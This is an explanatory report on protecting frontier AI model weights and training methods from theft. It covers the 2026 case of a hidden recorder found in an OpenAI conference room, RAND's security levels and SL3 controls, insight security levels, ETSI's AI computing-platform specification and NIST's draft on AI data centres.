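On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searched an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco for surveillance equipment and found a hidden audio recorder, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The thumb-sized device was plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports.

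The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November, so the account of his conduct is the prosecution's allegation.

According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no security camera when somebody planted the device. Cameras elsewhere showed the arrested engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which recorded him going in and checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar device in a bag containing his identification.

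Three physical controls apply, and they performed very differently. ISO/IEC's guidance on secure areas (7.6) advises organisations to forbid unauthorised recording equipment and to inspect empty rooms periodically. The inspection worked well, since investigators believe that the device had been there for only about two days. It is less clear how much of this was luck. If a company searches a room every 90 days, a device planted at a random time will stay there for an average of:

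90 ÷ 2 = 45 days

Monitoring of the premises (7.4) had a gap where the most sensitive conversations took place, which OpenAI closed only after the discovery. The entry control (7.2) also looks weak. If the allegations are correct, an engineer without permission entered the room at least twice, so either the door had no lock that checked permissions or he got past one.

Records of his computer use also showed internal searches about executives' calendars and meeting rooms, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Such records help an investigation, but an alert on every search like this would mostly produce false alarms, because nearly everyone who looks up a meeting room does so for ordinary reasons. An alert might be practical if it covered only repeated searches about restricted rooms by people without access to them.

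Prosecutors and the defence disagree about whether a foreign government was involved. Prosecutors say the engineer, a Saudi national, was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also say he may have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The complaint does not allege spying, and his attorney denies any foreign involvement. The defence points out that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship, as UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports. The judge considered him a flight risk and kept him in custody.

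OpenAI says it has no indications that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but this does not cover what was said in meetings. Prosecutors say that meetings in the room covered sensitive research and unpublished technical progress, and a few sentences about a new training method could be worth more to a competitor than many files. The building standards do not cover office conference rooms, so a developer has to identify such rooms in its own risk assessment.

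Daily Pakistan reports that OpenAI restricted the suspect's access in stages and timed his dismissal with the FBI so as not to disrupt the investigation. Waiting gave investigators the camera footage but left a suspected insider in the building. If a suspect can read checkpoints, the developer should remove that permission first, perhaps under cover of routine maintenance, so that the rest of the investigation can proceed without haste.

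### The public record on weight theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. The 2026 incidents described here don't change that, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported losing any. (Copying a model through its answers is a separate problem, because the attacker never obtains the weights themselves.)

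This is only partly reassuring. A thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so training continues and the developer may notice nothing. Unless the thief reveals the theft, it becomes public only if the developer detects and discloses it. Both steps have failed in documented cases. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, and might never have found them if his public appearance in Beijing hadn't prompted a search.

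OpenAI's earlier breach illustrates the second step. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an employee forum, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the separation between those and the messaging systems apparently held. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and they believed the culprit was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The press reported the breach about 15 months later.

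That decision was compatible with ISO/IEC 27001. Control 5.5 requires an organisation to maintain contact with relevant authorities, but the organisation largely decides which incidents to report unless a law or contract specifies them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputes his description of its security and says it dealt with the incident before he joined.

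A rough calculation shows how much the lack of confirmed thefts can tell outsiders. Suppose that developers detect half of all weight thefts and disclose half of those they detect:

Chance that one theft becomes public: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Chance that one theft stays hidden: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

Chance that three thefts all stay hidden: 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42

Chance that ten thefts all stay hidden: 0.75¹⁰ = 0.06

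On these invented figures, the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence against ten thefts but poor evidence against one or two. It is weakest as evidence about intelligence services, the attackers who worry frontier developers most, because they have every reason to use a stolen model in secret. A criminal who sells the weights or an activist who publishes them exposes the theft.

A developer's statement that it has found no sign of theft can be much stronger evidence, depending on where it looked. On 8 December 2023, Google could truthfully have said that it knew of only a few improper uploads by Ding, although its records contained evidence of more than 1,000 others. In a useful statement, the developer would specify which systems the investigators examined, how far back the logs go and whether the intruder could have altered them. An outside investigator could confirm those details without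 publishing the logs.

### Whether the companies were certified

The public evidence of certification is patchy, especially for the older cases:

| Incident | Evidence of ISO/IEC 27001 certification at the time | Coverage of the affected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | The certificate described earlier dates from 2024, so it doesn't establish Google's status during the uploads | Enterprise customers and selected production infrastructure, with no mention of internal design files |
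| OpenAI's messages, early 2023 | OpenAI's current announcements don't establish what it held then | Unknown |
| OpenAI's conference room, September 2026 | OpenAI advertised a certificate | The listed scope consists of products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the API |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic lists a certificate for its commercial products | The public list does not establish whether sales and personnel software is in scope |

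The two 2026 incidents are not enough to judge the standard by. A certified company can suffer a breach outside the scope of its certification or from a risk that its managers had accepted. The weights apparently stayed safe, but the companies might have separated their models from their office systems without any standard, and the intruders may not have tried to reach the models.

Judging the standard's effect would require comparing breach rates at similar companies with and without certificates. If nine out of ten AI developers were certified, certified companies would suffer about nine out of ten breaches even if certification made no difference. Differences in detection also distort breach counts, because a company that searches its conference rooms finds more recorders than one that doesn't.

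Individual incidents are more useful for checking whether a company learns from them. If the affected systems are in scope, an auditor could use clause 10.2, which covers correcting failures, to ask Anthropic which other vendors' software it has tested since October and OpenAI how many of its other restricted rooms still have no camera.

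## RAND's five security levels and its 2026 control set

ISO/IEC 27001 leaves each company to decide how capable an attacker its defences should stop. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five classes of attacker, estimates which attacks each could carry out, and defines a Security Level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. A developer that claims SL3 is therefore claiming that it could probably stop the corresponding class of attacker.

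RAND (2024) covers only the theft or copying of frontier models' weights. It leaves out sabotage, poisoned training data and the theft of training methods, although it acknowledges that they matter. RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to defend than most secrets. A file of several terabytes takes time to steal, and few tasks require anyone to read all of it.

### Five classes of attacker

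RAND defines the classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget in dollars | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to 1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to 10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, or one employee with access | Several months | Up to 1 million | SL3 |
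| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to 10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to 1 billion | SL5 |

OC stands for operational capacity. Attackers in OC4 can also use state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

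The budget rises tenfold from the first class to the second, then a hundredfold, tenfold and a hundredfold. The steps between levels are therefore unequal, and a developer at SL4 may still be far from SL5. The budgets also understate what states can do, because an intelligence service that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

OC3 includes both a group of ten criminals with no access to the company and a single employee who has little hacking skill but has permission to read the weights. RAND groups them because robust protection against either requires a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's data centre files, would belong in this class.

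### 38 ways to steal weights

RAND then lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It sorts them into nine categories and scores how feasible each vector is for each class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. One example from each category shows the range:

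| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting flaws in the access system's own code | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
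| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software before the developer gets it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reading emanations and other side channels | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 4 | 5 |

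Some of these attacks are well within an amateur's budget. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND included an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, RAND included it if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several of them knew of cases that were not public.

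The scores came from interviews with 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others included government security officials, industry security specialists and insider-threat experts. They suggested scores, commented on drafts and debated the results at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

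The scores are easy to misread as the odds of losing a model. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so a better-defended developer would face lower odds. An attack also counts as successful if it merely brings the thief closer to the weights, and a full theft usually takes several such steps. On the other hand, each score covers a single operation. Suppose that five criminal groups independently try an attack with a 30 per cent chance of success, which RAND would score as 2:

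1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

At least one group would succeed about 83 per cent of the time, so a developer with many attackers can still face a high risk when the score is low.

### Who may reach the weights at each level

RAND used the scores to assign each safeguard to a level. A safeguard against a particular vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. By this rule, SL1 must cover 10 of the 38 vectors, SL2 15, SL3 29, SL4 37 and SL5 all 38. RAND then adjusted the levels with its experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

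The biggest jump is at SL3, where bribery, extortion, wiretaps and direct physical access to sensitive systems become feasible for the attacker. A developer can then no longer rely mainly on good software and passwords.

The rules on access to the weights also become stricter at higher levels. At SL1, the developer controls and logs access to sensitive assets, gives people only the permissions they need and requires multi-factor authentication. At SL2, it also stores the weights only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices.

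SL3 adds interfaces that resist copying. Most people who use a model need its answers, not the file, so the developer can let them send instructions to a server that holds the weights and returns only the results. Some researchers may still have to inspect small parts of the weights to find a fault. Suppose that the interface at the example facility lets each account read 100 megabytes a day:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 100 megabytes a day = 20,000 days, or about 55 years

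A thief would make almost no progress with one stolen account but could finish in 200 days with 100 accounts. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the total across all accounts.

At SL4, the developer has to consider that an authorised person may be a foreign agent. RAND gives "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets its own person hired, a score of 1 for criminals but 3 for OC4. Breaching hardware defences and collecting emanations also become relevant at this level.

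The highest levels rely heavily on isolating networks. RAND (2024) says in its announcement of the report that some measures needed against the most capable states are not yet feasible. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its name and target attacker from RAND's top level.

RAND also listed seven priorities for developers that wanted to start immediately. They include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, hiring outside teams to attempt break-ins, and using confidential computing. RAND found in 2024 that none of these measures was in wide use, but judged that developers could put them all in place within a year.

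### The 262 controls for SL3

The 2024 levels gave developers goals and suggested measures but left much of the detail to them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, fills in that detail for one level with 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. They address 31 high-feasibility attack vectors and are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

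The count of 31 vectors differs from 2024, when 29 vectors scored above 1 for OC3, so RAND must have revised the list, the scores or the cut-off.

Starting from SP 800-53 is practical because many security teams already know the catalogue and NIST publishes procedures for assessing its controls. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company has followed good but general advice, such as "reduce the number of people with access", and are more likely to agree about whether it has met a control with a written test.

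The timetable is demanding. A developer that started from nothing and wanted to finish in six months would have to complete:

262 controls ÷ 26 weeks = about 10 controls a week

A frontier developer would already have some of the controls, such as logging and background checks, because these are common under ISO/IEC 27001. The remaining controls are likely to be the hardest to implement because they may require the developer to rebuild the tools that researchers use every day.

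### From one attack vector to its controls

A list that links each control to an attack is more useful than a plain list, because the developer can see which attack it would be less protected against if it left a control out. RAND's earlier set of controls for model weights, which the comparison with ISO/IEC 27002 drew on, includes such links. For example, it links the control on encrypting weights and restricting access to four threats from published lists, including model theft and attacks on the AI supply chain.

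The same reasoning also works from the attack to the controls. For example, one of RAND's attack vectors is additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. RAND scores it 2 for amateurs, 3 for criminals and insiders, and 5 for both classes of state attacker. At the example facility, a thief who could not get into the main checkpoint store might look for copies on a training machine's own disk, in a backup at another site or on a failed disk awaiting destruction.

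The developer could choose the following controls from the NIST catalogue. The selection is an illustration, not RAND's own list:

| Control in SP 800-53 | What the developer would do about extra copies |
|---|---|
| CM-12 Information location | Record every place that holds a checkpoint, and who can reach it |
| AC-6 Least privilege | Let only the recovery software and a few named people read the copies |
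| SC-28 Protection of information at rest | Encrypt checkpoints on local disks as well as in the main store |
| CP-9 System backup | Protect the copy at the second site as carefully as the original |
| MP-6 Media sanitization | Erase or destroy failed disks before they leave the building |
| SC-7(10) Prevent exfiltration | Limit outgoing traffic, and regularly test whether data can get out |

The record of locations comes first because the other controls protect only copies that the developer knows about. It also shows which copies the developer could delete. Suppose that every copy has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming exposed by mistake, independently of the others:

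With 21 copies: 1 − 0.99²¹ = 19 per cent

With 5 copies: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 5 per cent

On these invented figures, deleting 16 copies would cut the risk by about three quarters without new technology. But the developer would have fewer checkpoints to return to if it discovered sabotage late. RAND's framework covers only theft, so it doesn't help the developer weigh that tradeoff.

### SL3 beside ISO/IEC 27001

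The same facility looks quite different under the two approaches:

| Question | ISO/IEC 27001 | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer protect? | Information within a scope it sets itself | Model weights |
| Against whom? | Whoever its own risk assessment identifies | Organised criminals and insiders |
| With which controls? | Any it considers necessary, checked against a list of 93 | A set of 262 |
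| Does it cover sabotage and outages? | Yes | No, RAND's levels concern theft |
| Who confirms it? | An accredited certification body | Nobody with official standing |

SL3's main advantage is that it specifies the attacker to defend against. The developer in the earlier example could accept a risk by scoring its likelihood as 1 out of 5. That score would be hard to defend for the risk of a bribed employee, because RAND's experts estimate that OC3 has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding with bribery against an ordinary technology company. The developer could argue that its own defences are better, but it would have to show why.

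SL3 also specifies the asset to be protected, which is the model's weights. Although a company can obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its chatbot that leaves out the training cluster, it cannot sensibly claim SL3 for a model while ignoring the cluster that writes its checkpoints. RAND expects developers to protect weights in five environments: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation at another organisation.

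In exchange, the developer loses flexibility. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels to let organisations fit security to their own needs. It considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but less so when a failure could harm society, because companies left to themselves may reach "wildly different" views of how much security is enough. A fixed list, however, may distract a company from its particular problems. A likely example is the accelerator fabric, where ordinary network controls may not work.

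RAND addresses its measures to AI developers, but at the example facility the developer leases the building, and the operator employs the guards and controls the doors. The developer would have to write the relevant physical controls into its lease and check that the operator follows them. Otherwise an attacker could bribe a guard whose employer has never adopted SL3.

The developer could use both approaches by listing all 262 controls in its Statement of Applicability and including the training facility in its certification scope. An accredited auditor would then have a reason to examine the controls. The certificate still wouldn't mention SL3, but a customer who read it with the Statement of Applicability would learn far more than from either approach alone.

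### Judging whether a developer has reached SL3

RAND describes its 2024 benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so no official body decides which level a company has reached. This became a problem in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on the security of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said assessments put both companies at or slightly below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify this.

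Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, agrees with the rating. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". It also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection and treats model security as a main priority.

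"Slightly below SL3" could mean either that a company has not finished the paperwork for ten minor controls or that it has no working programme against insiders. An assessor who used the 262 controls could publish how many are missing and which attack vectors they affect, without revealing exactly where the weaknesses are.

Companies can also cite a RAND level without adopting its measures. In its safety framework, one developer promises security "generally aligned" with a RAND level and explains that this refers to RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this qualifier vague. The criticism seems fair, because a company could share the goal of stopping criminals and still lack the defences to do it.

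A proper audit scheme would have to be built. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to find lessons for AI. Until such a scheme exists, SL3 is most useful inside a company, or in a contract that lets a customer or government agency send its own assessors.

### Secrets that fit into a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how, such as training methods, that make AI systems better or cheaper. A developer can lock weights, which are large files, in a few places, but can't do the same with insights that may be in code, documents, messages, slides and researchers' heads.

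They are valuable because they reduce the computing power that a model needs. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the amount required to reach a given performance halved about every eight months:

2^(12 ÷ 8) = 2.8

The same hardware could therefore do almost three times as much each year as the year before. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to exploit a stolen method. However, the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

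The example facility's cap on outgoing traffic would barely slow down a written description of such a secret. At 12.5 megabytes a second, 1,000 words of plain text, or about six kilobytes, would take:

6 kilobytes ÷ 12,500 kilobytes a second = 0.0005 seconds

A researcher could also explain the idea to someone over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, most of them from the 2024 report. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, and learning secrets from former employees. The hidden recorder at OpenAI would fall under internal surveillance, another of the six.

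The extension defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement the protection of weights. A company that thinks attackers are more interested in its weights than its methods may choose, for example, SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the methods.

The main safeguard is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them:

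| Level | Who may know an insight | Examples of other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | People with access under ordinary security rules | Software that detects intrusions |
| ISL2 | Teams that need it for their work | Secure channels for sensitive research; exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Named members of formal compartments | No personal devices for AI research; controls on copying text and capturing screens |
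| ISL4 | Members of compartments separated by encryption, with two people required for the most sensitive material | Shielded rooms; remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | People with security clearance or similar vetting, none of whom belongs to two top compartments | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

The ISL3 controls on copying text would have obstructed Ding, who pasted Google's material into a notes application, and compartments would have limited how much he could see. A spy who wants everything has to recruit only one person if 300 researchers share it all, but ten if the developer divides them into ten compartments with no overlap. Each approach is another chance for someone to report the spy.

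Compartments hurt research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed on compartments, the importance of staff security and the lower levels, but disagreed about spending on the higher levels. Some with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. This seems to reflect a difference in experience, since the latter are more likely to have seen the attacks these measures guard against succeed.

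A newer problem is that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal one compartment's methods to a researcher in another. At ISL4, the developer bans assistants that run outside its own systems. An internal assistant would still need the same permissions as the person using it to keep the compartments separate.

### Whether the levels depend too much on opinion

A critic could object that the levels look more scientific than they are, because each one depends on scores from a few dozen experts and a small change in a score can move a safeguard to another level. Side channels, which include emanations, score 1 for criminals and insiders. If the experts had settled on 2, protection against emanations would have moved from SL4 to SL3, and the example developer would have to consider it much sooner. RAND reports that side channels were among the vectors on which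 the experts differed most.

RAND replies in part that no better method exists. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a method based only on publicly known cases would underestimate the danger. RAND also disregarded any opinion that known cases contradicted. A developer still has to make an estimate, and the judgement of 32 people is probably better than that of one company's security team, which may be under pressure to keep costs down.

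The objection is also weaker for SL3 than for the levels above it. The experts agreed much more about the first three classes of attacker than about states, and they largely agreed that insiders are a serious danger. SL3 is therefore a reasonable level to turn into a detailed list first.

The age of the scores is a bigger weakness. RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024, and marked seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. Since then, AI agents from the start-up Cathedral have broken into Anthropic's business systems, which Cathedral's human researchers had failed to do. If agents can do the work of several specialists, an attacker with 10,000 dollars may be able to do what once took a well-funded gang. The scores need regular revision. The attacker classes do too, because they count people, which is a poor way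 to measure an operation that software carries out.

### Whether 262 controls become a checklist

A developer could also treat the 262 controls as boxes to tick. Suppose that it implements 95 per cent of them:

262 × 0.05 = 13 controls missing

A high percentage of controls in place can hide a serious weakness, because a thief needs only one route. If several of the missing controls concern backups, the main checkpoint store may be very hard to break into while a copy at another site is easy to steal. A record of the gaps for each attack vector would reveal this weakness.

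RAND says that its benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise distinguish a company that reaches the same goal in a slightly different way from one that consistently falls short. Because a team could use this room for judgement to excuse its shortfalls, somebody outside the team should decide whether its approach meets the goal.

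The definition of SL3 suggests a better check than counting controls. The developer could hire ten experienced professionals for several months, give them a budget of a million dollars, and ask them to steal a harmless file of the same size from the checkpoint store. On the earlier invented figures, the example cluster costs 1.92 million dollars a day to run:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,920,000 = 0.52 days

The test would cost about as much as half a day of computing. It would not cover extortion, which has a score of 4 for this class of attacker, because hired testers could not lawfully blackmail staff or threaten their families. To test its defences against insiders, the developer could secretly ask a trusted researcher to try to take the file, and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

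## The ETSI specification and the NIST draft for AI data centres

RAND's SL3 controls cover only model weights. In mid-2026 two standards bodies published broader texts. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a specification for the machines that train and run models, which manufacturers can already follow when designing equipment. NIST issued a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres as groundwork for guidelines it has not yet written.

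### What ETSI means by an AI computing platform

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers platforms that host AI applications, from one server to a cluster. It divides a platform into three layers. The hardware layer holds the accelerators, storage and network equipment. The basic software layer includes the operating system and the tools that divide a machine between users. The top layer contains the machine-learning frameworks and the management software. In the example facility, the platform would be the developer's servers and everything that runs on them, but not the fence, guards or cooling plant.

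ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters a great deal in its six groups of basic safeguards:

| Group | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Disable debugging ports after manufacture; forbid remote access to "root" accounts, which have unlimited rights | None |
| Integrity | Verify software as the machine starts | Verify a model before running it |
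| Data protection | Protect data on its way in and out, and exchange it only with authorised parties; back up the settings needed for recovery | None |
| Audit | Log events that involve models and datasets; restrict access to the logs | Prevent changes to log entries |
| Response | None | Detect abnormal traffic, intrusions and suspicious activity in the operating system |
| Resilience | None | Monitor the accelerators' health; provide a safe mode for recovery |

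A platform with no intrusion detection could therefore meet every requirement in these groups. This is a serious weakness for a facility that expects skilled intruders, though the developer can also adopt the recommendations.

The ban on remote root access would require the example developer to give its administrators remote accounts with narrower rights, since they can't log in to 5,000 servers in person. A thief who stole one login could then do less damage. ETSI also suggests using the BMC, the controller on each server's board, to run the safe mode, but an intruder who had already taken over that controller could interfere with the recovery. The developer would first need an independent way to verify the controller's firmware.

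### Protecting a model in storage, in transit and in use

ETSI adds seven services specific to AI. The first, which is required, keeps models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit. ETSI recommends that customers who share a platform manage their own encryption keys. It also recommends hardware-bound decryption, in which only a machine with a designated accelerator can decrypt the model, so a checkpoint copied to any other machine would be unreadable.

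ETSI considers this most useful for small sites near users, where a model runs on one known device. It is harder to use in a training cluster, where accelerators often fail. If only the accelerators that wrote a checkpoint could read it, the developer might lose access to its backup after replacing a few of them. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep a list of authorised replacements, and an intruder who could add an accelerator to that list could read the checkpoints.

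For models in use, ETSI requires isolated environments, and an advisory annex explains how to build one with confidential computing:

1. An administrator requests a protected environment, and the management software checks the administrator's permission and the available capacity.
2. The server measures its own software, normally by computing hashes, and sets up an isolated area.
3. The accelerator does the same and sends its measurements to the server.
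4. The server verifies those measurements before it trusts the accelerator.
5. If the security policy calls for encryption between the two, they agree on a key.

Even a root administrator of the operating system cannot then look inside. In the example facility, where the developer runs the machines itself, this would protect the weights from the developer's own administrators and from anyone who stole their logins.

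Two gaps remain. The training code has to read the weights, so an attacker who altered that code could still send the weights out of the protected environment. The procedure also covers only the connection between a server and its accelerators. A frontier run connects thousands of servers through the accelerator fabric, and ETSI gives no equivalent procedure for those connections.

Another required service isolates customers who share an accelerator. It must prevent customers from accessing each other's share of the processor and memory, or exceeding their own quotas. ETSI prefers fixed hardware partitions to having customers take turns on the same circuits. The example developer does not share its cluster, so this service would matter only if it rented out spare capacity between training runs.

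### Recovering a training run and recording how a model was made

A platform that trains models must be able to recover an interrupted run. ETSI requires it to detect faults in chips, servers and the network, and to resume training from the point where the fault occurred. The benefit is easy to estimate. The example cluster costs 80,000 dollars an hour on the earlier invented figures. If it saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure wastes 15 minutes of work on average:

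80,000 × 15 ÷ 60 = 20,000 dollars per failure

Meta reported nearly nine interruptions a day for Llama 3. At that rate, the waste would exceed $170,000 a day.

ETSI intends the same service for cyberattacks, where it could do harm. Resuming from the latest good checkpoint is best after a hardware fault, but after sabotage the latest checkpoint may contain the damage, in which case an automatic restart would continue training a corrupted model. The developer should let the software restart by itself after ordinary faults, but require a person to choose the checkpoint whenever there are signs of an intruder.

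ETSI also recommends keeping a model bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model. It can list the training and test data, any earlier model the developer built on, the model's structure and its measured accuracy. During training, the software sends this information to the platform, which computes a hash or digital signature and returns a proof. An investigator can use the proof to check that nobody has altered the record. If the developer learned that one of its datasets was poisoned, the inventories would show which models had used it.

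The proof shows that the record hasn't changed, not that it was true when entered, so a developer that entered the wrong dataset would still receive a valid proof. ETSI adds that the proof's format needs standardising before such inventories can spread widely. It also warns that a detailed inventory helps attackers plan, and suggests dividing the entries into a public class and a private class with strict access control.

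Protected logs are another required service. ETSI suggests a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many log entries into a single top hash. Changing or deleting any entry changes the top hash, so if an administrator deleted evidence of a theft, the new hash wouldn't match the original. This works only if the original is stored where the administrator can't reach it. ETSI recommends that the platform be able to send logs to a trusted third party, which would meet that condition.

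The remaining service, also a recommendation, looks for attacks made through a model's inputs and outputs.

### Whether a platform can be certified

ETSI does not provide a certification scheme or test methods for the specification. The specification includes a conformance form on which a supplier can mark the provisions its product supports, but ETSI copied the form from a European standard for internet-connected consumer devices. The form covers default passwords, software updates and how easily users can delete their data, but has no entries for accelerator isolation or training recovery.

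A buyer could test some requirements directly, for example by trying to log in remotely as root or plugging a debugging tool into a server. Other provisions are too vague for a clear pass or fail, such as the recommendation that attack detection add "minimal" overhead. ETSI also describes the internal connections between the platform's security components as not testable and treats them as advice. A testing company could still sell certificates of conformity, but it would have to devise most of the tests itself, so two certificates might mean quite different things.

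The specification also adopts without change the threat analysis in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), so that analysis is older than the specification's date suggests. ETSI added material on large language models and malicious prompts in later drafts, but a designer who wants to know what attackers can do today needs a newer source.

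### NIST's four zones

NIST's draft, SP 800-239, is newer on that point. Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, the large machines that scientists use for simulations, and divide an AI data centre into the same four zones:

| Zone | Contents | At the example facility |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Accelerators, servers and the fast networks between them | The 5,000 servers and the fabric |
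| Data storage | Local disks, file systems and object stores | Training data and checkpoints |
| Access | Logins, data transfer machines and the gateway for outside requests | Researchers' logins and the routes by which data should enter or leave |
| Management | Scheduling, configuration, monitoring and logs | The management plane and the security team's tools |

The zones are useful because they show which movements of data are normal. A checkpoint travels between the computing and storage zones many times a day, but it should almost never enter the access zone, so an alarm on that movement would rarely go off by mistake.

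Guo and Tomlinson then look for the differences between the two kinds of facility. Scientific simulations traditionally use precise numbers that take four or eight bytes each. AI training uses two bytes and increasingly one, which saves memory and power. It also makes a model easier to steal. If the example developer stored its weights at one byte per parameter, the file would shrink to one terabyte, and the time needed to send it out over the facility's internet connection would halve:

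1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The access zone differs most between a supercomputer and an AI data centre. A supercomputer serves a limited group of researchers, while an AI data centre may answer requests from the public, fetch documents from other companies' systems and work with AI agents. Its gateway therefore has to filter content and count usage as well as check logins, and its management zone needs more monitoring.

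The example facility only trains models, so it has no public gateway, and a small group of known people use it for one very large job. In these respects it is more like a supercomputer than a chatbot service, so security advice for supercomputers should suit it fairly well.

### NIST's main threats and remedies

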